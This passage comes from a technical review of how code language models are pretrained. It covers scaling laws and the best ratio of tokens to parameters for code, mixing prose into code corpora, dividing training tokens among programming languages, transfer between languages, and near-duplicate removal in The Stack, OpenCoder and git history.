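The exponents also imply that halving the loss from limited training takes about ten times as many tokens of code, while halving the loss from limited model size takes only about four times as many parameters.

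### The test at a fixed cost

To check the fit, Luo and colleagues trained three more models with a budget of 5.36 × 10²¹ operations each, beyond the range of the original runs. They compared the Chinchilla law with Farseer, a longer formula that Li, Zheng and colleagues developed from about a thousand training runs in *Predictable Scale* (2025). In Farseer, the benefit of extra tokens depends on the size of the model.

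| Tokens per parameter | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Measured loss | Chinchilla prediction | Farseer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 | 127 | 0.2568 | 0.2657 | 0.2593 |
| 150 | 2.27 | 341 | 0.2538 | 0.2623 | 0.2535 |
| 424 | 1.34 | 567 | 0.2585 | 0.2629 | 0.2558 |

The model trained on 150 tokens per parameter had the lowest loss. The loss was 1.2% higher at 20 tokens per parameter, the usual ratio for prose, and 1.9% higher at 424. The best ratio for code is therefore much higher than the usual ratio for prose, but using the prose ratio raises the loss only slightly.

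The exact optimum is uncertain. Luo and colleagues chose 150 tokens per parameter because Farseer predicted it, and they tried nothing between 20 and 150. Both formulas also predicted that 424 would beat 20, but it did slightly worse. Hoffmann and colleagues found their optimum for prose by fitting a parabola to losses measured with the same amount of compute. A parabola fitted to these three losses, with the ratio on a logarithmic scale, is lowest near 80 tokens per parameter. Three points are weak evidence, but 80 is still four times the figure for prose.

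The gap between code and prose may also be smaller than 150 against 20 tokens per parameter. Li and colleagues found that 20 is right for prose only at budgets of about 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations, and that the best ratio rises with larger budgets. The three test runs had a larger budget, so the best ratio for prose at that budget was probably above 20 as well. Ratios counted in tokens also depend on how the tokenizer splits the text, so *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) restates the rule for English as about 60 bytes per parameter, and finds that the best value differs between languages. Token length alone could hardly explain a sevenfold difference, though.

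The figure of 150 may not hold for much larger models. Luo and colleagues expect the best ratio for code to keep rising with the budget, and their published Chinchilla fit implies a rise of about 70% for every tenfold increase. But when Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their analysis on GitHub code, the best ratio hardly changed with the budget and if anything fell slightly.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, showed how much such forecasts depend on the formula. They refitted Li and colleagues' main set of runs, which used mostly prose, and projected the best ratio of tokens to parameters for a budget of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The Chinchilla law gave about 380, while their own formula, which adds one constant to it, gave between 20 and 40.

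Luo and colleagues preferred the Farseer law for the 117 code runs, where its average error was 0.82% against 1.03% for the Chinchilla law. When Videau and colleagues refitted the same runs, the plain Chinchilla law did better, with an error of 0.28% against 0.89% on runs inside the fitted range. This weakens Luo and colleagues' suggestion that there may be no limit to improvement from scale. They based it on their Farseer fit, which has almost no floor under the loss, but that floor depends heavily on which formula is used and how it is fitted.

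### What a gap of 1% means for competence

A model with 2.27 billion parameters, trained on 150 tokens per parameter, did slightly better than one almost three times its size trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Training them took about the same amount of compute, but the smaller model would need much less to run. That is a good reason for anyone building a coding assistant that must respond quickly to use more training tokens rather than more parameters.

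It is much harder to say whether the model would also write better programs, because Luo and colleagues report losses, not pass rates. The best evidence on how loss relates to pass rates comes from Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, which is also the source of the internal codebase used to measure loss. They tested open coding models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on benchmarks for writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code. They first gave every model brief extra training on the answer format, so that models would not lose marks for badly formatted answers.

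*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) had reported that scores rise linearly as the loss falls. Xuyang and colleagues found instead that the logarithm of the score rises linearly. If they are right, the same drop in loss raises a strong model's score by more points than a weak model's.

The correlation was strong, at −0.956, but the typical error was 5.7% on public code and 9% on the internal codebase. Xuyang and colleagues conclude that loss is not yet accurate enough to calculate a model's score. The relationship was also much weaker for SQL alone than for Python alone. A 1% gap in loss could therefore come with a visible difference in pass@1 or none. The error might be smaller for models that differ only in size and amount of training, as Luo and colleagues' models do, but nobody has measured it for such models.

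*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) found that the best split between parameters and tokens depends on which skill is measured, so the ratio that gives the lowest loss may not be best for every skill. For example, 150 tokens per parameter may be about right for predicting a company's production code but not for solving HumanEval problems.

### Why code would need more text

Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition. A programming language has few rules, and programmers combine them in familiar ways, so a model learns the common patterns early. After that, it must train on a lot more text to encounter anything new. A larger model, however, can better learn how simple constructs combine into complicated algorithms. This would explain why extra parameters helped more with code than with prose, while extra tokens helped less.

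There is good evidence that code is repetitive. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) builds on an earlier finding that software is about 8 to 16 times more predictable than English. When the researchers removed syntax markers such as brackets, semicolons and keywords, the remaining code was even more repetitive. The repetition must also come from what programmers write, including the names they choose and the way they call functions.

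Removing copies of files, which a later section covers, eliminates only part of this repetition. OpenCoder's developers had already removed duplicates and near-duplicates from the corpus, and the models still needed far more tokens than the prose rule gives. Two programmers who independently write a loop to read a file line by line will produce nearly the same text, and no sensible filter would discard both files.

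From this, Luo and colleagues conclude that improving the data is more effective than "blindly increasing data quantity". They suggest, for example, showing models more high-complexity code. The argument is reasonable. If ten times as much code only halves one part of the loss, even a modest improvement in the corpus could help more.

But they never varied the amount of repetition or the quality of the code, so they can't say how much a better corpus would lower the loss, or even confirm that repetition is why the models need so much data. The validation code could also have contributed. It came from professional engineers at one company, while the models learned from public GitHub code, and a model may need to read a lot of public code before it meets enough that resembles the company's. Hoffmann and colleagues had also suggested, as speculation, that larger datasets help only if the quality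 is high.

All 117 models learned from the same mixture of languages, so the fitted curve can't show whether OCaml needs more tokens than Python. The other paper called *Scaling Laws for Code* fits a separate curve for each language.

### Adding prose to the code

If good code is scarce, developers could fill out the corpus with ordinary prose, which is plentiful. Luo and colleagues tested this by repeating all 117 runs twice, once with 70% code and 30% prose and once with 30% code and 70% prose. They scored all 234 additional runs by their loss on code.

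According to the fitted curves, prose helps small models that have little code to learn from. At 31.6 million parameters, the mixture with 30% prose gave a lower loss than pure code until the model had read nearly 300 code tokens per parameter. The mixture with 70% prose was the best of the three only below 5 code tokens per parameter. At 173 million parameters, both mixtures had lost almost all of their advantage. At 940 million, pure code was better at every ratio of code tokens to parameters, and the more prose the corpus contained, the worse the model did.

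Luo and colleagues suggest that prose gives a small model general knowledge and keeps it from overfitting a small amount of code. In a larger model with plenty of code, the prose takes up capacity and pulls the model away from the text it will have to predict.

There are two reasons to be careful with the first half of this result. The smallest model trained had 201 million parameters, so the curves for 31.6 million and 173 million are extrapolations, and the clearest benefit of prose appears at these untested sizes. The comparison also counts only code tokens. With the same number of code tokens, a model whose training data is 30% prose trains on 43% more text, which takes 43% more computing power. Luo and colleagues describe prose as a help when resources are limited, but they measured something closer to the effect of adding prose to a fixed amount of code without counting the extra computing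 power. The uncounted training strengthens the second half of the result, because the larger models did worse with prose despite having more training.

A coding assistant may still need to learn from more than code, because writing a program from a description requires understanding a request in English, while predicting a company's source code doesn't. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) reports that the developers of Mify-Coder, a small coding model, settled on 78% code, 12% prose and 10% mathematics by testing the model on several benchmarks instead of relying on loss on code alone. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026), which varied 30% of a corpus and kept the rest fixed, similarly recommends that models meant to write code train mostly on the material closest to the task, and that developers limit the share of synthetic data.

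## Dividing a fixed budget of tokens among languages

A developer who has decided how many tokens a model will train on must still divide them among languages. The easiest way is to use code in the proportions in which programmers have published it, which means a lot of Java and almost no Haskell. Giving Haskell more tokens leaves fewer for Java. Two groups varied the mixture to measure how much a model improves at the scarce languages and how much it worsens at the common ones.

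### Rebalancing GitHub's mixture

The earlier experiment, *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution* (Orlanski, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), is now mostly of historical interest because its best model solved fewer than 15% of Python problems at the first attempt. The researchers collected public code in 14 languages, used simple rules to remove poor files, and dropped near-copies. Java made up 37% of what remained, and Python and C++ about 17% each. The seven languages with the least code (Dart, Lua, Rust, C#, R, Julia and Haskell) together made up less than 5%, and Haskell alone 0.02%. C# is plentiful on GitHub, so its scarcity was peculiar to this corpus.

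BabelCode, a tool built to score the models, converts programming problems and their tests into many languages, as MultiPL-E does. It covered HumanEval and three sets of tasks in which the model translates a working program into another language.

The Unimax balancing method takes a total token budget and a limit on how many times the model may read any one file. Starting with the language that has the least code, it allots each language an equal share of the remaining budget. If a language can't fill its share even when its files are repeated up to the limit, the unused tokens go to the remaining languages.

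Suppose the budget is 100 billion tokens, training can pass over each language's code at most twice, and four languages have 1, 10, 60 and 200 billion tokens of distinct code. An equal share is 25 billion tokens, but the smallest language can supply only 2 billion in two passes. That leaves about 33 billion for each of the other three. The second-smallest can supply only 20 billion, so the two largest split the remaining 78 billion and get 39 billion each. If the budget were divided in proportion to each language's distinct code, the four would get about 0.4, 4, 22 and 74 billion.

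The limit is there because older balancing methods could repeat a tiny language thousands of times, which is known to harm a model.

Orlanski and colleagues trained models of three sizes, each on the natural mixture and on four balanced mixtures, limited to one, two, three and four passes. The table compares the natural mixture with the balanced mixture limited to three passes, which they judged the best compromise for writing programs. It gives the percentage of HumanEval problems solved within 100 attempts, averaged over the languages in each group.

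| Parameters | Tokens read | Scarce languages, natural | Scarce languages, balanced | Common languages, natural | Common languages, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 8.0 | 12.9 | 20.6 | 17.6 |
| 2 billion | 40.4 billion | 16.4 | 24.1 | 36.0 | 31.5 |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 32.3 | 38.6 | 49.6 | 46.9 |

The natural mixture served scarce languages badly. Even the largest model solved 12.5% of the problems in Haskell, against 52.9% in Python.

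The headline gains are larger than the table suggests. Across all tasks, sizes and balanced mixtures, pass@k was 12.34% higher than with the natural mixture, and 39.70% higher in the scarce languages (66.48% on HumanEval and 30.77% on the translation tasks). These are relative gains, which can be very large when the starting pass rate is close to zero. The smallest model, for example, went from 2.4% to 10.0% in Haskell, a gain of more than 300%. That model's percentage gains in the seven scarce languages average nearly 120%, but its average pass rate across them rose by only about 60%.

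But performance in the common languages fell by a relative 12.94% on HumanEval and 19.58% in translation. The loss was much smaller for the largest model. Averaged over all tasks, the smallest model lost 39.70% in common languages and the largest 2.47%. The figure 39.70% appears twice, which seems to be a coincidence, since the detailed scores support both uses. The balanced models' programs compiled and ran about as often in the common languages as before, but they passed fewer tests. With fewer tokens in these languages, the models apparently lost some skill at solving problems but hardly any command of the syntax.

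With a single attempt per problem, which is closer to ordinary use, the exchange looks less attractive. The largest model's average rose from 6.5% to 8.0% in the scarce languages and fell from 11.9% to 10.4% in the common ones. The average over all 14 languages did not change.

### Why larger models gained less from balancing

Larger models did not consistently gain more from the extra Haskell. The relative gain on HumanEval in scarce languages shrank from 111.85% for the smallest model to 68.38% and then 19.22% as model size increased. In percentage points, as in the table above, the gain went from 4.9 to 7.7 to 6.4, with no clear trend.

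Much of this follows from how Unimax works. If there is only a little Haskell code, three passes over it give the same number of tokens whatever the budget. In the natural mixture, Haskell's tokens grow with the budget, and the largest model's budget was five times the smallest's. As the models grew, the unbalanced ones therefore got closer to the balanced ones in Haskell tokens, because the balanced ones had already used all the Haskell code there was. Because size and budget increased together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

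Repeating the code did little to make up for the shortage. On HumanEval problems in scarce languages, programs from the model trained on the natural mixture passed 5.13% of the tests on average, compared with 9.53% for the balanced model limited to one pass over any file and 10.48% with a second pass. Orlanski and colleagues concluded that a model learning to write programs benefits most from code it has not seen before.

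C# behaved differently from the other scarce languages. With the natural mixture, the largest model solved 47.9% of the problems in C#, ten points more than in Go, although the corpus had six times as much Go as C#. Giving C# more tokens didn't help. Its score was 44.8% with the three-pass limit and no higher than 47.9% with any other limit. C# resembles Java, which dominated the natural mixture and lost the most tokens to balancing. The model probably learned much of its C# from Java, and Orlanski and colleagues likewise attribute the uneven gains of their largest model to transfer from Java, Python and C++.

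### One language at a time: 420 models

To divide tokens sensibly, a developer would want to know how quickly a model learns each language and how much training on each one helps with the others. Yang, Guo and colleagues set out to measure both in the other paper called *Scaling Laws for Code*, from December 2025. They did more than a thousand training runs, which took the equivalent of 336,000 hours on one Nvidia H800 chip.

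They first trained 420 models, each on only one of seven languages (Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go and Rust). For each language, they trained ten sizes of model, from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters, on six amounts of code, from 2 to 64 billion tokens.

The corpus contained equivalent programs in all seven languages, with Python as the common reference. On GitHub, Python and Java files differ in purpose as well as syntax, so comparing them partly means comparing data scripts with business software. Matched programs remove most of that difference. The complete corpus had 900 billion tokens of code, far too much for people to translate by hand, so a model presumably wrote the versions in the other six languages, though the paper does not explain how.

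Yang and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula separately for each language. The formula predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens, with an exponent for each and a constant for the loss that remains however large both become. Both exponents were largest for Python and notably smaller for Rust.

Yang and colleagues infer from this that extra tokens help more in Python than in Rust, but the exponent alone isn't enough to establish that. Adding 1% more tokens lowers the loss by roughly 1% of the product of the exponent and the part of the loss that more tokens can still remove. Extra tokens could therefore help more in a language with a smaller exponent if the model had much more left to learn in it.

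### Why a low floor is not a high pass rate

The floor was lowest for C#, followed by Java and Rust at about the same level, then Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. Yang and colleagues explain the order by how much freedom a language gives the programmer. C# has strict types and consistent naming conventions, while Python allows many styles. If models did translate the corpus from Python, Python may also have the highest floor because its files would be the only ones written by humans, and human code tends to be less uniform than machine-written code.

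In either case, the floor measures how predictable the text is. Loss is an average over tokens, and a wordy language has many easy-to-guess tokens, such as brackets, type names and standard opening lines, which lower the average. In a later experiment, models trained on two passes over 64 billion tokens of one language had a loss of 0.35 per token in C# and 0.75 in Python. Suppose the same program takes 300 tokens in C# and 140 in Python (these lengths are invented). The total loss would be 105 for both, so the two programs would be equally hard to predict, although C# looks twice as easy per token.

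Whether a program passes its tests also depends on a few tokens, such as the condition that ends a loop. Learning to predict the other tokens lowers the loss but doesn't correct failing programs.

Pass rates from the same project support this. Yang and colleagues trained larger models on the full corpus plus 100 billion tokens of educational web text, and tested them on MultiPL-E. The corpus held equivalent programs in every language, so each language should have had roughly the same amount of code, though they give no breakdown. In one version of the training data, they shuffled all the files together. In the other, they placed each program next to its translation, so that the model read the two as one document. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

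| Language | 1.5 billion parameters, shuffled | 7 billion parameters, shuffled | 7 billion parameters, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 22.6 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| C# | 15.2 | 37.3 | 32.9 |
| JavaScript | 21.7 | 36.0 | 37.3 |
| Python | 19.5 | 34.2 | 26.2 |
| Java | 5.7 | 14.6 | 32.3 |

The larger shuffled model scored between 34% and 40% in the four languages other than Java. With about 160 problems per language, that six-point spread could easily be chance. The order of the scores doesn't follow the floors either. C# has the lowest floor of the seven languages, but the smaller model did worse in it than in Python, which has the highest.

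When languages had similar amounts of similar code, most of the gap between them disappeared. That is fairly good evidence that unequal data causes much of the gap elsewhere, at least among these popular languages. The comparison does not include scores for Go and Rust.

Java is the exception, and the reason is unclear. Its score more than doubled when the training data placed programs beside their translations. Reordering the data probably wouldn't have helped that much if the model couldn't solve the problems. More likely, the model trained on shuffled data often wrote Java in a form that the tests rejected.

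Yang and colleagues recommend pairing because it raised the average at every model size, including from 32.5% to 33.8% for the model with 7 billion parameters. All of that gain came from Java, and the average of the other four languages fell from 36.9% to 34.2%.

### Replacing a second pass with another language

Yang and colleagues then measured how much training on one language helps a model with another. They trained 28 models on 128 billion tokens each. Seven were baselines, each trained on one language with two passes over the same 64 billion tokens. The other 21 covered every pair of the seven languages, with one pass over 64 billion tokens of each language in the pair. They compared each two-language model's loss on each of its languages with the loss of that language's baseline.

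Yang and colleagues define the gain from a second language as the mixed model's loss minus the baseline's, and they treat a positive number as an improvement. Lower loss is better, so the definition has the sign reversed, and the gains they report are actually the baseline's loss minus the mixed model's. The baseline loss for Java is 0.903 in their text but 0.794 in their main table.

The table's heading lists the loss columns in the wrong order. The percentages match the losses in every row if the columns are in the order Python, TypeScript, Rust, Java, Go, JavaScript, C#. So 0.903 is the right baseline for Java, and 0.794 is the loss on Java after mixing it with TypeScript. The table below gives the corrected results as the percentage by which a second language reduced the loss. A minus sign means that the loss rose.

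| Tested on | Baseline loss | + Python | + Java | + JavaScript | + TypeScript | + C# | + Go | + Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.753 | – | 1.4 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −1.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 |
| Java | 0.903 | 6.0 | – | 12.6 | 12.1 | 20.6 | 10.7 | 12.4 |
| JavaScript | 0.542 | 5.5 | 3.0 | – | 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| TypeScript | 0.535 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 | – | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| C# | 0.346 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.7 | – | 1.9 | 2.0 |
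| Go | 0.433 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 3.0 | – | 2.9 |
| Rust | 0.395 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | – |

Six of the seven languages gained from every partner. Python gained only from Java, and results on Python got slightly worse with each of the other five languages. The benefit was also mostly one-sided. Adding Python lowered the loss on Rust by 3.9%, but adding Rust raised the loss on Python by 2.7%.

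The corrected table gives less support than Yang and colleagues suggest to their conclusion that languages with similar syntax, such as Java and C#, help each other most. Java gained 20.6% from C#, but C# gained only 1.9% from Java, about the least it gained from any partner. JavaScript and TypeScript, which are nearly the same language, both gained more from Python than from each other. Python was the best partner for four of the six other languages. If the corpus did consist of Python programs and their translations, that might be because only the Python programs were written by people, but nobody has tested this.

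Java's large gains are also suspect. Its baseline loss was more than twice Rust's, although the loss floors estimated from the 420 single-language models were about the same for both. Java's loss was also high in all the mixtures, so one bad training run can't explain it. The Java data probably differed in some way from the rest, which would fit Java's strange pass rates. Without Java, the gains range from 1.2% to 5.5%.

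Some of these gains may come from the model seeing new text, because the baseline models repeated old text, and a model learns less from a second pass. A third set of models, each trained on 128 billion distinct tokens of a single language, would have shown how much of the gain was transfer between languages. Repetition is a fair baseline for a language like OCaml, where it is the realistic alternative, but for Python or Java a developer could often find more distinct code instead.

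But none of the seven languages is scarce, and each model had 64 billion tokens of the language it was tested on. Transfer from other languages should matter more when a language has less code of its own. That would reconcile this table with BabelCode, where C# had only about half a billion tokens in the largest model's natural mixture and apparently benefited greatly from Java. Yang and colleagues list scarce languages among the topics they did not explore.

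*Parallel-SFT* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) introduces a fine-tuning method that helps a model apply what it learns in some programming languages to others. After this training, the model's internal representations of equivalent programs in different languages were closer together. Wu, Wang and colleagues hypothesize that this helps transfer. If a model represents a sorting function in much the same way in Python and Rust, improving its sorting in Python should also improve its sorting in Rust.

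### Equal shares against guided shares

Yang and colleagues finally combined the two kinds of measurement into a formula for dividing a budget. It keeps the Chinchilla form but makes each of its constants depend on the mixture. The exponents and the floor become averages of the single-language values, weighted by each language's share of the tokens. Transfer enters through the number of tokens, which the formula replaces with an effective number:

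effective tokens = tokens × (1 + γ × the sum over all pairs of pᵢ × pⱼ × τᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two languages, τᵢⱼ is how much one helps the other according to the mixing experiment, and the constant γ sets the overall weight of transfer. A mixture of languages that help each other therefore counts as a larger corpus than it is.

Taken literally, the formula would give odd advice. Moving tokens from Python to C# lowers the average floor, simply because C# is easier to predict, so a developer who minimised the predicted loss would have a reason to favour C# whatever users needed. Yang and colleagues gave Python more tokens, so they evidently relied on judgement as well as the formula. They gave balanced amounts to pairs with strong transfer, such as JavaScript and TypeScript, and less to languages that they thought a model learns quickly. (They name Rust as the example in one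 place and Go in another.)

They tested this guided split with two models of 1.5 billion parameters. Both were trained on 400 billion tokens, 350 billion of code and 50 billion of educational web text. One model's code was divided evenly, with 50 billion tokens for each language, and the other's followed the guided split.

Yang and colleagues report that the guided model had a higher average pass@1 on MultiPL-E and that no language's score fell much. Their text doesn't give the size of the gain. They trained only one model of each kind, and a model of this size solves only about a fifth of the problems, so a small difference could be due to chance. They also scored translations with BLEU, which Chen and colleagues had already found to be a poor measure of whether code works.

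The more serious limitation is that guided shares were compared with equal shares, which were possible only because the matched corpus had as much Rust as Python. A developer working with public code could not use equal shares and would start from GitHub's proportions, as in BabelCode, or from a rough correction of them, and nobody has compared guided shares with either.

### What developers do in practice

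Published descriptions of coding models seldom explain how the developers chose each language's share of the tokens. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) presents models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, and its abstract describes a corpus organised by kind of material. Pretraining starts with code facts, repository code and completion data, and a middle stage adds reasoning and records of agents at work. The abstract does not mention language shares, so it is not evidence that anyone has adopted the guided method.

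Rough corrections by hand are easier to document. Without needing a formula, the StarCoder 2 team made the amounts of Java and Python roughly equal, and Luo and colleagues reduced the amount of Java.

For the strongest models, a better division of training tokens might reduce the tokens they use to solve a problem more than it raises their pass rates. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, tested five recent models on problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, controlling for difficulty. They describe coding agents as very effective in many languages, but found that token use varied sharply and consistently between languages. In unfamiliar languages, agents repeatedly wrote programs that did not compile and had to try again.

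## Removing duplicate files: The Stack and its successors

Copied files distort the count of how much code each language has, which is the starting point for any plan to divide tokens among languages. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Stack*, downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories containing 51.76 billion files, of which only 5.28 billion were distinct. Many of the distinct files differed from another file by just a few words. Removing copies makes a corpus much smaller but removes little that a model could learn from, so it is a fairly clean test of whether a smaller, better corpus can beat a larger one.

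### Finding near-copies among millions of files

A program can easily remove exact copies by computing a hash of each file, a short code that depends on the file's entire contents, and keeping one file per hash. Near-copies are harder to catch because changing a single character produces a different hash, so a copy with a new date in its header counts as a new file.

The program splits each file into words, then groups them into short overlapping sequences, usually of five words. The function `def add(a, b): return a + b` has seven words (def, add, a, b, return, a, b), which make three sequences of five. The Jaccard similarity of two files is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences across the two files. If a copy renames `add` to `plus`, only the last sequence, "a b return a b", stays the same. The two files then share one of five distinct sequences,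 so their similarity is 0.2.

One edit lowers the similarity much less in a longer file. A file of 54 words has 50 five-word sequences if none repeats. If a copy differs in one word near the middle, five sequences change, so the files share 45 out of 55 and their similarity is 0.82. If the copy differs in two words that are far apart, the files share 40 out of 60, and their similarity is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.7, a common choice, the program discards the copy with one changed word and keeps the copy with two.

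Measuring this for every pair of files would take far too long, because The Stack's 23.58 million permissively licensed Python files form about 278 trillion pairs. MinHash instead replaces each file with a short fingerprint. It uses a scrambling function to turn every sequence in a file into a number, and keeps only the smallest number. Every sequence in two files is equally likely to receive the smallest number, and the files' smallest numbers match only if both files contain that sequence, so the chance of a match equals the Jaccard similarity. With 256 different scrambling functions, each file gets 256 numbers, and the share that match estimates the similarity, typically to within about 0.03.

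Locality-sensitive hashing then finds the likely matches without comparing every pair. The program cuts each fingerprint into bands and puts two files in the same bucket if all the numbers in at least one band agree. For two files with similarity s, and b bands of r numbers each, the chance of sharing a bucket is

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

*Zyda* (2024), which describes a corpus of mixed text and code, gives 9 bands of 13 numbers as the setting for a similarity threshold of 0.8. With this setting, two files share a bucket 93% of the time if their similarity is 0.9, 8% if it is 0.7, and 0.1% if it is 0.5, so the program spends little time on unrelated files.

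Finally, the program forms groups and keeps one file from each. IBM's *Granite Code Models* (2024) measured the similarity of the pairs in each bucket before discarding any files, while Lozhkov and colleagues treated files in the same bucket as duplicates when they built The Stack v2. Many programs also chain matches, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one group, even if A and C are quite different. Kocetkov and colleagues limited this problem by checking that the files they kept still covered everything in the original group. Lozhkov and colleagues kept the copy from the repository with the most stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and forks, and used the latest commit date to break ties.

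### The 2022 experiment: one model, four corpora

Kocetkov and colleagues used single words instead of five-word sequences, with a threshold of 0.85. Across 30 languages, this removed 38.6% of the permissively licensed files and 53.7% of the data. A permissive licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute code with few conditions. Their licence detector found no licence in more than 80% of repositories, so limiting a corpus to permissive code discards most of GitHub.

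*The Stack: 3 TB of permissively licensed source code* tests how licence choice and the removal of near-copies affect models trained on Python. The researchers built one corpus from permissively licensed files and another from files under any licence or none, then made a version of each without near-copies. All four corpora were already free of exact copies. The researchers trained a model with 350 million parameters on each corpus for 235.9 billion tokens, so every model used the same amount of training compute. The table gives the results in percent. It lists corpus sizes before a final round of simple filters, like those OpenAI used for Codex.

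| Python corpus | Size (GB) | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 190.73 | 10.99 | 27.21 | 11.60 | 44.99 |
| Permissive, near-copies removed | 80.38 | 13.94 | 37.00 | 15.94 | 54.69 |
| All licences | 737.89 | 13.11 | 36.67 | 17.41 | 53.59 |
| All licences, near-copies removed | not published | 16.60 | 44.00 | 22.99 | 61.00 |

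If the largest corpus shrank in the same proportion as the permissive one, the fourth corpus was about 310 GB.

After near-copies were removed, the permissive corpus was a ninth the size of the uncleaned full corpus, and models trained on the two scored about the same on HumanEval. Removing near-copies raised pass@100 by 10 points for the permissive corpus and 7 points for the full corpus. Adding code under other licences raised it by 9 points before near-copies were removed and 7 points after. Removing near-copies therefore helped about as much as training on nearly four times more raw code. On MBPP with a single attempt, the extra code helped slightly more than removing near-copies.

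Corpus size still mattered after deduplication. Models trained on the large deduplicated corpus scored 7 points higher on HumanEval and 6 points higher on MBPP at pass@100 than models trained on the small one. This was true even though most of the added repositories had no licence that the detector could find, and a missing licence does not suggest careful work. For a developer who could use all the data, the best choice was to remove the duplicates and keep the rest.

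The small corpus's result is more surprising because every model trained on the same number of tokens, 235.9 billion. At three to four characters per token, that is about one pass over 738 GB of Python, four or five over 191 GB, and around ten over 80 GB. The model trained repeatedly on the same 80 GB did as well as the one trained about once on 738 GB. Yet in the BabelCode experiment, a second pass over languages with little data helped only a little.

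*Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) reviews two findings that suggest an explanation. Hernandez and colleagues found that when 0.1% of a corpus was repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters had no better loss than a model half its size. Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating a whole dataset brings diminishing returns only after about four repeats. Uneven repetition therefore seems to do much more harm than even repetition. In an uncleaned corpus, a popular file may appear hundreds of times in each pass, and a model may spend part of its capacity memorising it. Removing near-copies makes the repetition more even, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

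After training, Kocetkov and colleagues found that four of their corpora each had about 290 to 340 files containing the text of a HumanEval problem. They removed these files from the two cleaned corpora and trained again. HumanEval pass@100 fell from 37.00% to 36.01% for permissively licensed code and rose from 44.00% to 45.52% for all licences, while MBPP fell from 61.00% to 58.28% for all licences. Contamination therefore had little effect, though they searched only for exact copies of the problem text. These changes give a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs, and they are much smaller than the gains from removing near-copies.

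These models were tiny by today's standards, and Kocetkov and colleagues called for tests with larger models and other languages. Their figures for other languages do show how much copies can distort corpus size. Removing near-copies from the permissive corpus cut Go from 118 GB to 35 GB and C# from 128 GB to 57 GB. Go lost 71% of its data and Julia 42%, so raw totals exaggerate some languages' advantage over scarce ones.

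### Files or whole repositories

To train the family of coding models from China described in *DeepSeek-Coder*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024) removed duplicates by repository instead of by file. They joined all the files of a repository into one long document and looked for near-copies among these documents. They feared that removing individual files would leave holes in a project, and a missing file would leave the others calling functions that the model had not read. They also trained on whole repositories, placing each file after the files it depends on, so that a model could learn how the parts of a program fit together.

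Comparing whole repositories can miss duplicate files. If two projects include a copy of the same library but each has plenty of its own code, the repositories look different overall, and the comparison keeps both copies.

In *OpenCoder*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured how much removing duplicates matters. They started with 486 million Python files from GitHub, about 1,360 billion tokens, and deduplicated them by file, by repository, and by chunks of 4,096 tokens.

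| Unit of comparison | Tokens left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Chunks | 324.70 |
| Repositories | 99.47 |
| Repositories, then chunks | 72.40 |
| Files | 32.74 |
| Files, then chunks | 32.70 |

Removing duplicates by comparing whole repositories left three times as many tokens as comparing files. Of the tokens left by the repository comparison, about 52 billion were in files that exactly matched another file, and a further pass by file could remove 68 billion, or 68.4%. Huang and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three of the resulting corpora. The fewer tokens a corpus had left, the better its model did on HumanEval and MBPP. The corpus deduplicated by file gave the best results, followed by the corpus deduplicated by repository and then by chunk, and then the corpus deduplicated by repository alone.

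This is good evidence that the extra copies do harm, but it doesn't fully address Guo and colleagues' argument. HumanEval and MBPP test single functions, so a model can do well on them without knowing how the files in a project fit together. A model meant to repair large projects might benefit from training on complete repositories even if it writes slightly worse standalone functions. Testing this would require repository tasks, which Huang and colleagues did not use in this comparison.

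OpenCoder removed about 75% of its files as exact copies, and its search for near-copies removed only another 6%. The published settings may explain why that search found so few. With 16 bands of 128 numbers, two files need to be nearly 98% alike to have an even chance of sharing a bucket. If the paper swapped 16 and 128, the figure is about 72%, close to the usual threshold.

### Repetition in git history

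Most code corpora contain only the latest version of each project. Developers increasingly add the project's history, because a model can learn to fix bugs from the changes that programmers made. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes, records each saved change as a commit, so a file changed in 30 commits exists in 30 versions, each nearly identical to the one before.

Chopra, of the code-hosting company GitLab, measured this repetition in a random sample of 306 repositories in eight languages and in 25 older, larger projects. If a corpus includes every version of every file, the typical repository in the random sample contributes the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code, and the typical older project contributes 89. In the median repository of the random sample, only 8.7% of the text in a changed file was new. Exact matching removes almost none of this repetition, because no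 two versions are identical.

Near-deduplication does remove most of it. Chopra ran the script that BigCode, the project behind the first two versions of The Stack, had published for this purpose. With five-word sequences and a threshold of 0.7, it left about two copies' worth of code in both groups. A stricter threshold of 0.9 left between four and six. (SantaCoder, an early BigCode model, introduced the looser setting, which removed 16–20% more files than the one Kocetkov and colleagues had used.)

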